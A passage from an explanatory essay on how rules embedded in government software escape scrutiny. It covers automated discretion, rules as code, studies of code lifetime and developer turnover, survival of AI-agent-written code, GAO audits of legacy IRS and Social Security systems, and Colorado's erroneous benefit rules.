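Bovens and Zouridis, who described how officials handling Dutch student grants lost their freedom to judge each applicant, argue that when an agency automates, this discretion moves to the people who design the system. They distinguish agencies whose officials decide cases in person, agencies whose officials answer questions on a computer, and agencies whose system decides most cases by itself. In the last kind, designers and legal staff who never meet an applicant turn the statute into a decision procedure, and in doing so they settle in advance questions that officials used to settle case by case.

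The speeding experiment supports this argument's claim about designers. The students were given a statute and a set of facts, and they still had enough freedom to produce anything from no tickets to a ticket for every reading. The experiment is weaker evidence that discretion moved from police officers to designers, because nobody measured how 52 officers would have handled the same drive, and they might have varied just as much.

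An officer can use discretion case by case, letting off a driver who is rushing to a hospital and fining the next one, but a programmer who sets a tolerance of 5 miles per hour applies it to everyone who uses the road. Setting the tolerance is closer to making a regulation than to deciding a case, but it doesn't involve the public notice or debate that a regulation might require. Whoever writes a detailed specification takes over part of the programmer's discretion, which may be an improvement if that person has the authority to decide.

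The word "discretion" can also suggest more deliberation than there was. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers put wrong rules into American benefit systems, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. Colorado's benefit software and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which later led to litigation, both contained rules that the law did not support. When a designer makes a choice without noticing it, the choice still applies to every applicant, but the designer has no reasons to pass on to a successor.

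In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the speeding experiment, argue that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve or add human involvement at another. If cameras detect every violation, a person could decide which ones deserve a fine. They think many laws assume some leniency that perfect enforcement would remove. An agency can write leniency into code, as with the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in many red-light cameras, but someone still has to choose how much to allow.

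### An official version in code

*Rules as code* is the practice of publishing laws or regulations in a form that computers can execute. Its supporters would respond to these experiments by having the government translate the law once, in public. According to a 2026 consultation by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, each authority and software vendor now usually translates the law separately for its own system. This duplicates work and leads to inconsistent results. The Georgetown researchers report that no American government agency publishes its eligibility code as open source, so outsiders can't compare the versions.

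The OECD proposes that the state authorize an executable version of the law in force and share it as public infrastructure, an approach it calls Law as Code. Every condition in the code would link to the legal text it came from. The legal text would remain binding, and passages that call for judgment would stay identifiable so that nobody turns them into fixed rules without notice.

This would solve several of the problems above. The links would show later programmers where a number like the 4.3 came from. Different offices would be less likely to give the same applicant different answers. An official with the authority to choose between counting readings and counting runs could make that choice openly, and drivers could object to it.

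But an official version also fixes one interpretation. The OECD says that Law as Code does not affect how the law is interpreted. That is true of the binding text, but harder to defend for the cases that computers decide. If the government adopted one of the 52 speeding programs, drivers would get consistent tickets even if the program misapplied the law. The choice of interpretation can have serious consequences. In a study of Italy's electoral law that Bae cites, competing readings elect different deputies on the 2022 data.

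The promise to keep judgment visible also depends on somebody noticing that judgment is needed. Phrases like "reasonably certain" or "sufficient acknowledgment" make the need obvious. A speed limit doesn't define how long an offense lasts, but a programmer may not notice the gap because nothing in the wording signals it. The researchers learned how much the gap mattered by comparing programs that handled it differently. Once every agency uses the same code, such comparisons no longer happen by accident, and an error can spread to all of them at once.

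A government could keep some of the benefit by having several teams or models code a law independently before it adopts an official version. A solver like Vernie and Grabmair's could list the cases on which the versions disagree, and officials could decide those cases and record why. This wouldn't catch mistakes that all the versions share, and the decisions wouldn't be final, because courts can later read the law differently. Australian courts can't give advice in advance because they may rule only on an actual dispute, so an agency there would have to publish its code before finding out whether a judge agrees.

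## Measurements of how long code lasts and what departures cost

Later managers inherit a programmer's version of a rule only if it stays in the program. Version control systems such as Git record every change to a project's files, along with its date and author. Researchers use these histories to measure how long lines of code last and how many people a project depends on.

### The lifetime of a line

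In *Software evolution* (2021), Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia tracked the code of 89 open-source projects, each with at least ten years of history and changes in at least 85 percent of its weeks. Programmers had added 290 million lines and had since deleted or changed 207 million of them. The researchers estimated how long it took for half of each project's lines to be deleted or changed, allowing for lines that were still there when the data ended. The median across projects was 2.37 years. In a quarter of the projects it took less than 1.54 years, and in another quarter more than 4.25.

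The researchers counted a line as gone after any edit except a change in spacing. If somebody renamed `weekly_income` to `weekly_pay` in the benefit program, the line containing the 4.3 would count as gone even though the rule was the same. They therefore also tracked individual names, numbers and symbols, which had a median lifetime of 2.93 years. Counting lines can also miss a changed rule, because a line that compares income with `limit` can stay untouched for decades while somebody changes the limit in another file.

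*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows that estimates of how long code lasts depend heavily on what counts as the end of a line. In 120 TypeScript projects, half of the lines were gone within 1.3 years if a moved or edited line counted as gone, but within 3.0 years if each line was followed through moves and edits until somebody deleted it. The 3.0-year figure may be somewhat too long, because the tracking software caught only about three in four deletions in Gurov's own checks. The software also treats a line as continuing if somebody changes 4.3 to 4.333. These figures all suggest that typical code in active projects lasts for a few years, though none of them measures the lifetime of a rule.

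### From a half-life to thirty years

Suppose an agency has 10 million lines of code, and every line has the same risk of removal each year, with a half-life of 2.4 years. After 30 years, or 12.5 half-lives, about 1,700 of those lines and hardly any of the original programmers' choices would remain.

But Spinellis and colleagues found that the risk falls as a line ages. They fitted each project's data to a Weibull curve, a formula that engineers also use for the failure of machine parts. Its shape parameter is 1 if the risk is constant and less than 1 if the risk falls with age. It was below 1 in all 89 projects, with a median of 0.52. Combining that value with a median lifetime of 2.4 years gives the second of these formulas:

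```
constant risk: share left = 0.5 ^ (years / 2.4)
falling risk:  share left = 0.5 ^ ((years / 2.4) ^ 0.52)
```

| Years since writing | Lines left, constant risk | Lines left, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 million | 6.4 million |
| 2.4 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 10 | 560,000 | 2.3 million |
| 20 | 31,000 | 1.2 million |
| 30 | 1,700 | 760,000 |

With a falling risk, more lines disappear in the first year, but a line that has lasted thirty years has only about a 4 percent chance of disappearing in the next year. More than 400 times as many lines are left at the end. The 760,000 figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system, because it combines two medians that may come from different projects, and the typical history in the sample covered only 13 years.

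The overall risk of a line being removed can fall even if no individual line gets safer, because the lines at higher risk go first. Suppose half of the 10 million lines have a half-life of one year, the other half have a half-life of ten years, and neither risk ever changes. Half of all the lines would be gone after about 2.6 years, much as in the real projects. After ten years, about 5,000 of the short-lived lines would remain, along with 2.5 million of the long-lived ones. After thirty years, 625,000 lines would remain, practically all of them long-lived.

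Real projects also differ in how quickly they remove code. Gurov estimated that the removal rate in a project near the top of the range was 12.5 times that in a project near the bottom, so old lines come disproportionately from projects that seldom remove anything. The thirty-year-old lines in a benefits system are therefore not a random sample of the original code, and probably overrepresent the parts that few people have had the reason or courage to change.

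### Why a line is still there

An old line of code may be useful, as the 4.3 would be if managers still wanted it. It may be harmless, for instance if it handles a form the agency stopped accepting in 1998. Or it may be determining the outcome of cases every day without anyone having noticed. The version history can look the same in all three situations.

Spinellis and colleagues suggest that some old lines acquire a "don't touch" status because developers are wary of changing anything that works. They found that developers who had been with a project longer tended to remove older lines. In 81 of the 89 projects, lines removed by their own author had a shorter median lifetime than lines removed by somebody else. People may be reluctant to touch other people's code, but the difference may also arise because authors correct their own recent mistakes and because only somebody else can remove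 a line once its author has left.

The researchers tested whether features of a line, such as its length or number of brackets, predicted how long it would last. In nearly all projects, these features explained less than a tenth of the variation. Gurov objects that the researchers did not state how this analysis handled lines still in the code. For the TypeScript projects, Gurov found one statistically significant effect using only removed lines, whereas a method that used all the lines found six.

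Even with the better method, Gurov could barely predict which lines in a project somebody would remove, because developers mostly remove code in bulk. In 45 percent of the deletions, they removed the whole file, and in another 19 percent they removed more than a hundred lines of a file at once. The 4.3 multiplier would most likely disappear when a team replaced the entire income calculation, whether or not anyone had an opinion about the number. If it stays, that is most likely because nobody has replaced the calculation, so its age is poor evidence that anyone wants it.

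These figures may also not apply well to government mainframes. Spinellis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample underrepresents proprietary and custom-built systems, closely managed projects, and languages that open-source programmers don't favor. A COBOL benefits system usually fits all of these descriptions. Its code might change faster, because the agency has to update it whenever the law changes, or more slowly, because few people can read it and nobody rewrites it for fun. Auditors report the ages of whole government systems, but a forty-year-old system could consist mostly of recent lines.

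### Projects that depend on one person

Naur held that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. Researchers can at least use version histories to measure how often such teams disappear. A project's *truck factor* is the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck before the project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, calculated it for 1,932 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each project, they identified a small group of developers who were the main contributors to at least half of the files.

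Fifty-seven percent of the projects had one key developer, and another 25 percent had two. The researchers counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this measure, 315 projects (16 percent) had lost all their key developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41 percent) survived, meaning that someone new became a key developer. Usually one new person was enough.

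Some of the departures may only have been long breaks. *Myth* (2024), a paper on core developers in open-source projects, cites a study of 18 projects in which 45 percent of core developers stopped contributing for at least a year. Avelino and colleagues tested several cut-offs for inactivity and found that even a two-year cut-off would wrongly count some active developers as gone.

In 52 percent of the surviving projects, the new key developers had all contributed before the old ones left, so they may already have shared some of their understanding. In another 41 percent, the new key developers had all arrived afterwards. These cases are a better test of Naur's view. They show that newcomers can take over a program, but not that they can do it from the documents alone, because they may have known the software as users or been able to write to its former authors.

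The researchers received 33 survey replies from new key developers. Seventeen said they had stepped in because they were using the software themselves. Twelve credited friendly and active owners or members, and only two mentioned clean, well-designed code. The most common barriers were a lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code. Old code that was impossible to understand was not among the common answers, although people who gave up for that reason would not have received the survey. Survival also means only that somebody took charge of much of the code, which a new maintainer can do without knowing why the old parts are as they are.

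An agency can't let its benefits program lapse the way volunteers can abandon a project, and it can pay somebody to take over the code. Avelino and colleagues caution against applying their results to closed-source software, and two respondents whose projects had company backing thought the risk hardly applied to them. But nobody outside the agency uses the code and offers repairs.

### Counting the files that leavers wrote

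In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge is lost when people leave a software project. They studied Google's Chrome browser and a commercial project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They attributed each line of code to the last person who had edited it, and treated a file as abandoned once at least 90 percent of its lines belonged to people who had left. They then counted the newly abandoned files in each three-month period.

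The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files per quarter, but the median was only 130 because a few quarters were much worse. Rigby and colleagues described these quarters with two measures from finance. The 95th percentile, which losses should exceed in only one quarter in twenty, was 642 files, and the average loss in quarters above that level was 797. However, Nassif and Robillard report in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* that the Avaya figures came from just eight quarters. Rigby and colleagues had to extend a smooth curve beyond the data to estimate losses that occur once in twenty quarters, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.

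Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including the browser. Most had frequent small losses and occasional very large ones. They also found that abandoned files often stayed in the software for a long time. This is probably the most relevant result for old rules, since a file can't preserve a rule once it has been deleted.

The method assumes that only the last person to edit a line understands it. If a programmer who knew nothing about benefits renamed a variable in the line containing the 4.3, the method would credit that programmer with knowing about the multiplier, while a caseworker who had discussed the 4.3 with the director would get no credit. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a review on the software research site It Will Never Work in Theory, expresses reservations about the measure for similar reasons but doesn't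 offer a better one.

Audris Mockus, one of Rigby's coauthors, had earlier studied how staff turnover affected customers in a large project at Avaya. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011) summarizes his finding that customers were more likely to report defects where people had recently left the organization. An influx of newcomers had no such effect, perhaps because managers gave them simple tasks at first.

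This is more direct evidence that departures do damage, but it comes from one project at an unusual time. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby note in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015) that Avaya was then experimenting with outsourcing and that layoffs were common. The defects could have come from low morale or hurried handovers as well as from lost knowledge. Customer-reported defects are also the wrong measure for a forgotten choice like the 4.3, because the program is doing what somebody wrote it to do.

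### What successors have to guess

For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard (2021) interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies, who described 41 situations in which their teams had lost knowledge. Some involved sudden departures, as when a colleague died or left on two weeks' notice, but others involved people who still worked for the same company. One developer asked a colleague for help with some earlier work, and the colleague took time to check, then apologized for not remembering it at all. Similarly, the person who typed the 4.3 may not remember it, even if the agency can still phone them.

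Several participants had to guess what code was for. One manager asked, "What's the intent behind this code?" At the largest company, staff who maintained old products sometimes could not tell whether a customer's complaint was justified. When a program did not do what the customer expected, staff did not assume that the program was right. An appeal to a benefits office could raise the same problem, but the applicant might be unable to pay the rent while staff worked it out.

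Good documents sometimes replaced the missing expert, but most participants who discussed documentation described obstacles. Documents were out of date, too general or impossible to find, and one manager mentioned recordings in an old format that staff might not be able to play. This partly supports Naur, but many of the complaints were about bad records, so they don't show what good ones could do.

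Teams also rebuilt lost knowledge by running the program, reading old support requests and talking to users. A manager at a small accounting software company described meetings in which staff asked what the program did, how it worked, and then "How do we want it to work?" Answering the last question means making a new decision, and if the answer is recorded in the same document as the others, a later reader may mistake it for the original intention.

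Robillard recruited participants through personal contacts and asked them for examples of missing knowledge, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is or what it costs. They do show what the file counts leave out. A file can count as abandoned without causing anyone trouble, and a team can lose track of an important reason even while the person who wrote the code still works there.

### Code written by AI agents

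Since 2025, AI agents have contributed enough code to open-source projects for researchers to compare how long AI and human code last. An earlier report by the company GitClear raised the worry that AI-assisted code was disposable, because the share of lines that programmers revised within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread. That trend alone can't show whether AI wrote the revised lines.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025. Agents or people had contributed the lines through *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of changes that a project can accept. Developers or agents later modified 28.0 percent of the agents' lines and 34.5 percent of the people's lines. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17 percent less likely than a person's to be modified at any given time.

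This result gives every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others each add ten lines that nobody changes. In that project, 91 percent of the lines were modified, but 1 percent of the pull requests were. When they gave every line in their actual data equal weight, a few huge contributions dominated, and the difference between agents and humans was no longer statistically significant.

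Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They estimated that agents' lines were changed or removed at 1.11 times the human rate, but the plausible range was 0.85 to 1.45, so there may be no difference. The reasons for the changes did seem to differ, as agents' lines were corrected, mostly to fix bugs, at 1.49 times the human rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed only 4.0 percent of the agents' lines and 2.7 percent of the human ones.

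Other researchers have reported that human code lasts longer. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran 88 analyses of the code from their earlier study to find out why the studies disagree. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every analysis suggested that their code survives longer than human code, though by varying amounts. The results for Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects suggested that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. That number fell to 3, no more than chance would produce, when they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depends on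 how one classifies the purpose of a change.

These studies suggest that agents' code survives its first months about as well as human code, and that survival varies more between projects than between agents and people. Xia and Miller point out that the comparison is imprecise because the code counted as human may include AI-written code that developers pasted in without labeling it. None of the studies can yet measure long-term survival, because the longest follow-up is about a year, less than half the median lifetime of a line in the older projects.

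Agents also make departures harder to count. If researchers applied Rigby's method to these projects, Copilot would count as a developer who never left, because new changes keep arriving under its name. But the session in which it wrote a particular line may have ended within the hour. Unless the agent wrote down its reasons, the only person who might know them is the developer who reviewed the change, and many changes get no review. Xia and Miller compared the rates at which agents' lines and human lines were later changed. They found that the ratio of the agent rate to the human rate was about 6 percent higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project accepted without review.

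## Audits of decades-old government benefit and tax systems

Few outsiders can read the code used to calculate tax bills or decide disability claims, so most public evidence about old government software comes from auditors, who examine whole systems and rarely individual lines of code. The main auditor of US federal agencies is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and wrote the year 2000 guide under its earlier name.

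### The eleven systems on the 2025 list

For GAO's *Information Technology* (July 2025), auditors asked 24 large agencies to each name the three old systems they most needed to modernize. The agencies named 69. The auditors scored each system on 16 attributes, including its age, programming languages, vendor support, cybersecurity risk and operating cost, and picked the 11 with the highest scores. GAO withholds the systems' names to avoid giving attackers a list of targets.

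| Agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Modernization plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | None |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | Complete |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Incomplete |
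| Homeland Security | 30 | No | Complete |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | None |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | Complete |

Both Treasury systems use COBOL and assembly language, which is close to a computer's own instructions and differs between types of machine. Seven of the 11 systems have known security weaknesses, and four run on hardware or software that nobody supports anymore.

These ages are not typical of government software, because agencies nominated their worst systems and the selection gave points for age. Some of the code is probably newer than the ages suggest, since the Environmental Protection Agency's 51-year-old system uses no outdated programming language, whereas the Energy Department's system, which is half as old, still uses one.

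GAO had drawn up a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no completion date for the tenth system. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring modernization plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. According to the IT contractor CGI, a member of the House introduced a bill in April, H.R. 8408, that would make agencies list every legacy system they use and write five-year plans for them.

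The British government published a comparable review, the *State of Digital Government Review*, in January 2025. It estimated that 28 percent of central government systems were legacy in 2024, and that the share reached 70 percent in some police forces and health service trusts. British guidance counts a system as legacy if, for example, its supplier no longer supports it or it costs too much to run. A forty-year-old program that its supplier still supports might not count, even if nobody can explain its rules.

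The American audits have the same gap. None of the example attributes GAO gives for its scoring covers whether staff can say where a program's rules came from. GAO also expects a modernization plan to include milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what will happen to the old system. An agency could meet all three requirements and still copy every rule into the new system without asking whether anyone still wants it.

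Other audits focus on security and money. The Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024) examined whether the agency's planning to replace old systems had made it more secure. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reviewed 68 projects that had received about $1.03 billion from a federal fund, and reported that 11 of them had saved a total of $13.5 million so far. Neither audit counted the forgotten choices in these systems. An auditor could roughly estimate the number by picking a hundred rules at random from the code and asking staff to explain each one.

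### The tax agency's master files

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has kept taxpayers' accounts in large databases since the 1960s. The most important is the Individual Master File. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), virtually every IRS application depends on its output, directly or through another system.

The IRS began replacing the file in 2009. It planned to replace selected functions by 2014, but later moved that date to 2023. By September 2024 it had spent $2 billion and expected to finish in fiscal year 2028. In March 2025 it told GAO that it had paused all its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities, and it later drafted nine initiatives to replace the 23 existing programs.

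The tax calendar makes it harder for the IRS to replace its old software. The agency had been considering a switch to a new processing engine but decided to wait until after the 2025 filing season. The delay could cost up to $70 million, according to a watchdog report described in *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (Government Executive, 2024). The agency has good reason to wait, because an error during filing season could affect millions of refunds, but it will have to maintain two systems for longer.

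Work continued despite the pause. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal year 2027 reports that the new engine has performed two critical processing steps since mid-2025. Programmers have also converted several earlier steps from the old code to Java, a widely used modern language, and used AI tools to improve the converted code. The IRS still aims to convert more of the assembly code in 2026 and 2027.

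More programmers will be able to read the Java version, so an arbitrary choice from 1970 may be easier to notice. But a faithful conversion copies the choice without the reasons for it.

### Social Security's COBOL

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in its programs in 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*. The agency uses the code to issue Social Security numbers and manage payments. In its 2017 modernization plan, the agency acknowledged that it had not substantially updated the core of its systems since the 1980s.

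In March 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a *Wired* report that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, planned to move this code to another language within months. Experts *Wired* consulted worried that rewriting it so quickly would cause failures.

Someone who read 1,000 lines of code a day, 250 days a year, would need 240 years to read the agency's 60 million lines. Software can translate code much faster than a person can read it, but somebody still has to decide which differences between the old and new results are mistakes. *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail* adds that the code changes every year because the law does, so a team would be copying a program that other people were still editing. The agency also has more than 4,000 technical systems, and the article reports that it was unclear how many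 involve COBOL.

There seems to be no public record of the agency having finished the rewrite or called it off. In June 2026, Commissioner Frank Bisignano sent Congress a seven-page account of the agency's progress and plans, *Statement for the Record* (Bisignano, 2026), which discusses technology throughout but does not mention COBOL or a rewrite. The improvements it lists are mostly ones the public would notice, such as shorter phone waits and a website that no longer goes down for 29 hours a week. The agency's October figures, in *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026), again featured waiting times, backlogs and online accounts. An agency can improve all of these without changing the rules for calculating a pension.

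### Unemployment insurance in 2020

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a laid-off worker's wages. Every state once ran its program on software written in COBOL. When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, new claims rose far above the previous record, and many state systems slowed down or crashed.

Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compared the 28 states that still used COBOL in these systems with the 22 that had replaced it. The main measure was spending on a large sample of credit and debit cards, relative to January 2020. The two groups' spending was similar until the national emergency declaration on March 13. It then dropped in both and recovered more slowly in the COBOL states. The size of the gap depends on what else the analysis takes into account:

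| Factors taken into account | Extra fall in COBOL states |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between states, and nationwide changes from day to day | 4.1 percentage points |
| The above and the 2016 Republican vote share | 2.8 |
| The above and COVID-19 cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| The above and five other state characteristics, such as poverty | 2.6 |
| The above and the unemployment rate | 2.4 |

Navarrete prefers the 2.8-point figure and uses it to estimate that outdated systems reduced economic output by at least $40 billion between April and July 2020.

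COBOL states leaned more Democratic and their residents stayed home more, so they would probably have spent less anyway. Adjusting for vote share removes almost a third of the original gap. Vote share is only a rough measure of caution, and a better measure might have removed more. The later adjustments make little difference, which suggests that those particular factors explain little of the gap.

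Even if the 2.8-point difference is accurate, it doesn't isolate the effect of the software. Navarrete uses COBOL as a sign that a state's whole benefit system was antiquated. Such a state might also have had a confusing website, no mobile version, or too few staff to process difficult claims. Navarrete therefore doesn't attribute the whole difference to COBOL, and points out that the language can do anything a modern one can.

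The data on delays also suggest that COBOL was a small part of the problem. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5 percent of claims took more than 70 days, both in states with COBOL systems and in states with newer software. In the second half of 2020, more than 15 percent did in both groups, and having a COBOL system added about 2.1 percentage points to that share. The true gap may be larger, because the figures leave out the time people spent trying to file a claim.

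Navarrete suggests that modernizing all 28 systems would have cost less than $500 million. This estimate assumes that every state could do it for $16.5 million, the price of one Wisconsin contract. That looks optimistic, given that the IRS spent $2 billion on a single file without finishing.

None of this measures whether the old programs contained rules nobody wanted. But the paper also describes how old code influenced a new national policy. Lawmakers wanted to raise the share of lost wages that benefits replaced, but they knew many state systems were slow to change, so they added a flat $600 a week to everybody's benefits.

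Suppose a worker used to earn $500 a week and the state's unemployment benefit replaced half. Raising the replacement rate to 100 percent would have paid the worker $500, but each state would have had to change its formula and apply it to every claimant's earnings. Adding $600 to the existing $250 was much simpler, and paid the worker $850. The typical recipient got more from unemployment insurance than from their previous job. Navarrete's source for the lawmakers' reasoning is one participant, Wendell Primus, an adviser to the Speaker of the House, who described it in a personal communication. If Primus is right, Congress paid many people more than their old wages partly because changing dozens of state programs would have taken too long. A historian who had only the law might conclude that Congress wanted to pay them more than they had earned.

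### Why an old rule stays in force

If a new director of the benefits agency wanted to replace the 4.3 with 52/12, a programmer could edit the line in a minute. But the number would probably stay, for several reasons.

Other programs probably depend on an old benefit program's calculations by now. The benefit program may send its monthly income figures to a childcare program, a program that writes letters, and a fraud check that compares them with its own calculation. If the agency changes the benefit program so that someone who earns $600 a week has a monthly income of $2,600 instead of $2,580, the fraud check might flag everyone who is paid weekly. The agency would have to find all the programs that use the figure and change them at the same time. At the IRS, more than 60,000 employees use a system that takes its data from the master files and sends updates back to them, so a change on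 either side can cause problems on the other.

The agency could find such problems in advance if it had tests for everything the program is supposed to do, but it usually has no complete list of those requirements for a program that has grown over forty years. The IRS still plans to create artificial tax data for more thorough testing, partly so that it can stop copying real taxpayers' records into its test systems. Real records are good for checking common cases, but a sample of them may not include a rare exception.

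Without a full set of tests, programmers are likely to check a changed program by comparing its results with the old program's. If the change replaced 4.3 with 52/12, the results will differ, and the programmers may put 4.3 back.

Experienced staff could explain which differences matter, but many of them are leaving. According to the IRS plan, new employees are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages, and the employees who know them are eligible to retire. Thousands of IRS staff resigned or retired early in 2025, which GAO warned could threaten the agency's ability to prepare its systems for filing season and put changes in tax law into effect. Kevin Walsh, who directed the audit of the 11 systems, explains in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that old systems cost more to maintain partly because the people who understood them have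 left.

Hiring programmers who know COBOL solves only part of this problem. In 2020, some came out of retirement to help state unemployment offices. They could read the code, but someone who had spent a career at a bank would not know why Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines handled a certain kind of claim the way they did.

Managers also have more reason to worry about a program that stops than about one that applies an outdated rule. If payments fail, claimants and journalists will call within a day. If the program converts weekly income in a way nobody has thought about since 1985, payments still arrive on time and look normal, so people have little reason to check the code. A director who accidentally delays payments by changing the rule will be blamed, but probably won't hear about it if they leave the rule alone.

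Agencies have no routine that requires anyone to reconsider the 4.3 figure, though they do for some other numbers. The IRS plan for 2026 and 2027, for example, includes updating code when interest rates change, so staff have to look at those rates whether or not anybody complains. A legislature can also give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless lawmakers renew it, but code normally has no such date.

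Agencies can find it hard to set up reviews of even whole systems, so they are unlikely to go through the individual rules inside them. GAO recommended that the board overseeing SSA's technology spending review systems already in use as well as new projects. SSA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026. At the IRS, staff had identified 107 of 334 legacy systems as candidates for retirement, but the agency's inspector general was dissatisfied with how it was updating, replacing or retiring legacy systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *IG Report Highlights Lack of Plans for Replacing Legacy Systems at IRS*.

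Auditors have documented the dependence on old systems, the retirements and the missing reviews. But the claims about what a director or programmer would do are inferences from their incentives, and nobody has measured how many old rules survive for each reason.

### What decades of correction can achieve

Defenders of old systems see the systems' age as an advantage. *Musk's Folly* (2025), a response to the plan to rewrite Social Security's code, argues that the agency has modernized its systems continuously since 1982 and that the existing ones work. It also argues that COBOL on a mainframe may be the right technology for many of the agency's needs, and that a single large rewrite would soon be out of date again. The agency admits that the core has changed little since the 1980s, but this is compatible with continuous modernization, because programmers can improve much of what surrounds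 a core without replacing it.

A strange exception in such a program may exist because somebody found and fixed a mistake in 1991. A new team that removed it to tidy up the code would learn its purpose only when the mistake happened again. Navarrete's data give this view some support. Before the pandemic, states with COBOL systems had a smaller share of claims delayed by more than 70 days than states with newer systems. The old systems did worse only when claims surged and the rules suddenly changed, which is when decades of adjustment to ordinary conditions would help least.

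But use corrects only the errors somebody notices. If a program wrongly refused everybody with an income of exactly $2,590, some of them would complain and a programmer would change `<` to `<=`. Rules that governments change every year also get regular attention, as do rules that produce obvious errors, such as a negative payment. Nobody complains about the generous 4.3, so after forty years it may have had no more scrutiny than on its first day. A program's age is therefore fairly good evidence that it handles common cases as people expect, but poor evidence that a plausible number nobody questions is correct. Even a rule that costs people money can escape correction if they can't see how the program reached its answer, and some people have had to go to court to find out.

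## Court cases and inquiries about rules in benefit software

A lawsuit or a public inquiry can make officials say under oath who chose a rule and why. Disputes in Colorado, Arkansas, Tennessee and Australia have produced enough evidence to compare the rules in benefit software with the law.

Code can depart from the law for several reasons. A programmer may make a mistake. Somebody may interpret an unclear law without anyone in authority reviewing the interpretation. The rule may be a forgotten choice, as the 4.3 would be if nobody at the agency could explain it. Or officials may know what the program does and want it to continue.

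### Colorado's wrong rules

In September 2004, Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, a single computer system to decide who could get Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) uses it as a leading example of how programmers alter rules when they turn them into code. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. Citron bases this figure on the state's notes on its corrections, so it covers only errors that somebody found.

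One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if they exceeded income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some errors wrongly granted benefits, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

State programmers wrote the rules into tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them. In a 2005 review, the consulting firm Deloitte attributed some of the errors to programmers who had misinterpreted policy. EDS had not tested whether the coded rules matched the law, and the state tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide.

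Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. Across all its programs, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. A caseworker's typing error could produce the same refusal as a wrong rule, and the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so nobody can say how many of the errors came from wrong rules.

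Claimants brought a class action, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps. Programmers corrected the rules over several years. They took about two years to fix the one on cancer patients, even though a newspaper had reported the problem in May 2005. In the meantime, officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's errors, and caseworkers entered false information to get the right results. Anyone who later studied the case records to learn how the program worked would find that false information about applicants.

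### A question nobody could trace

If a caseworker recorded that an applicant was homeless, the Colorado system also asked whether the person was a "beggar". Neither federal nor state policy called for this question, and it dismayed many caseworkers. Citron asked the state for the rule tables and any accompanying notes, but received only the lists of corrections. The programmers had apparently not recorded their reasoning, so Citron could not tell whether the question came from a programmer or an official.

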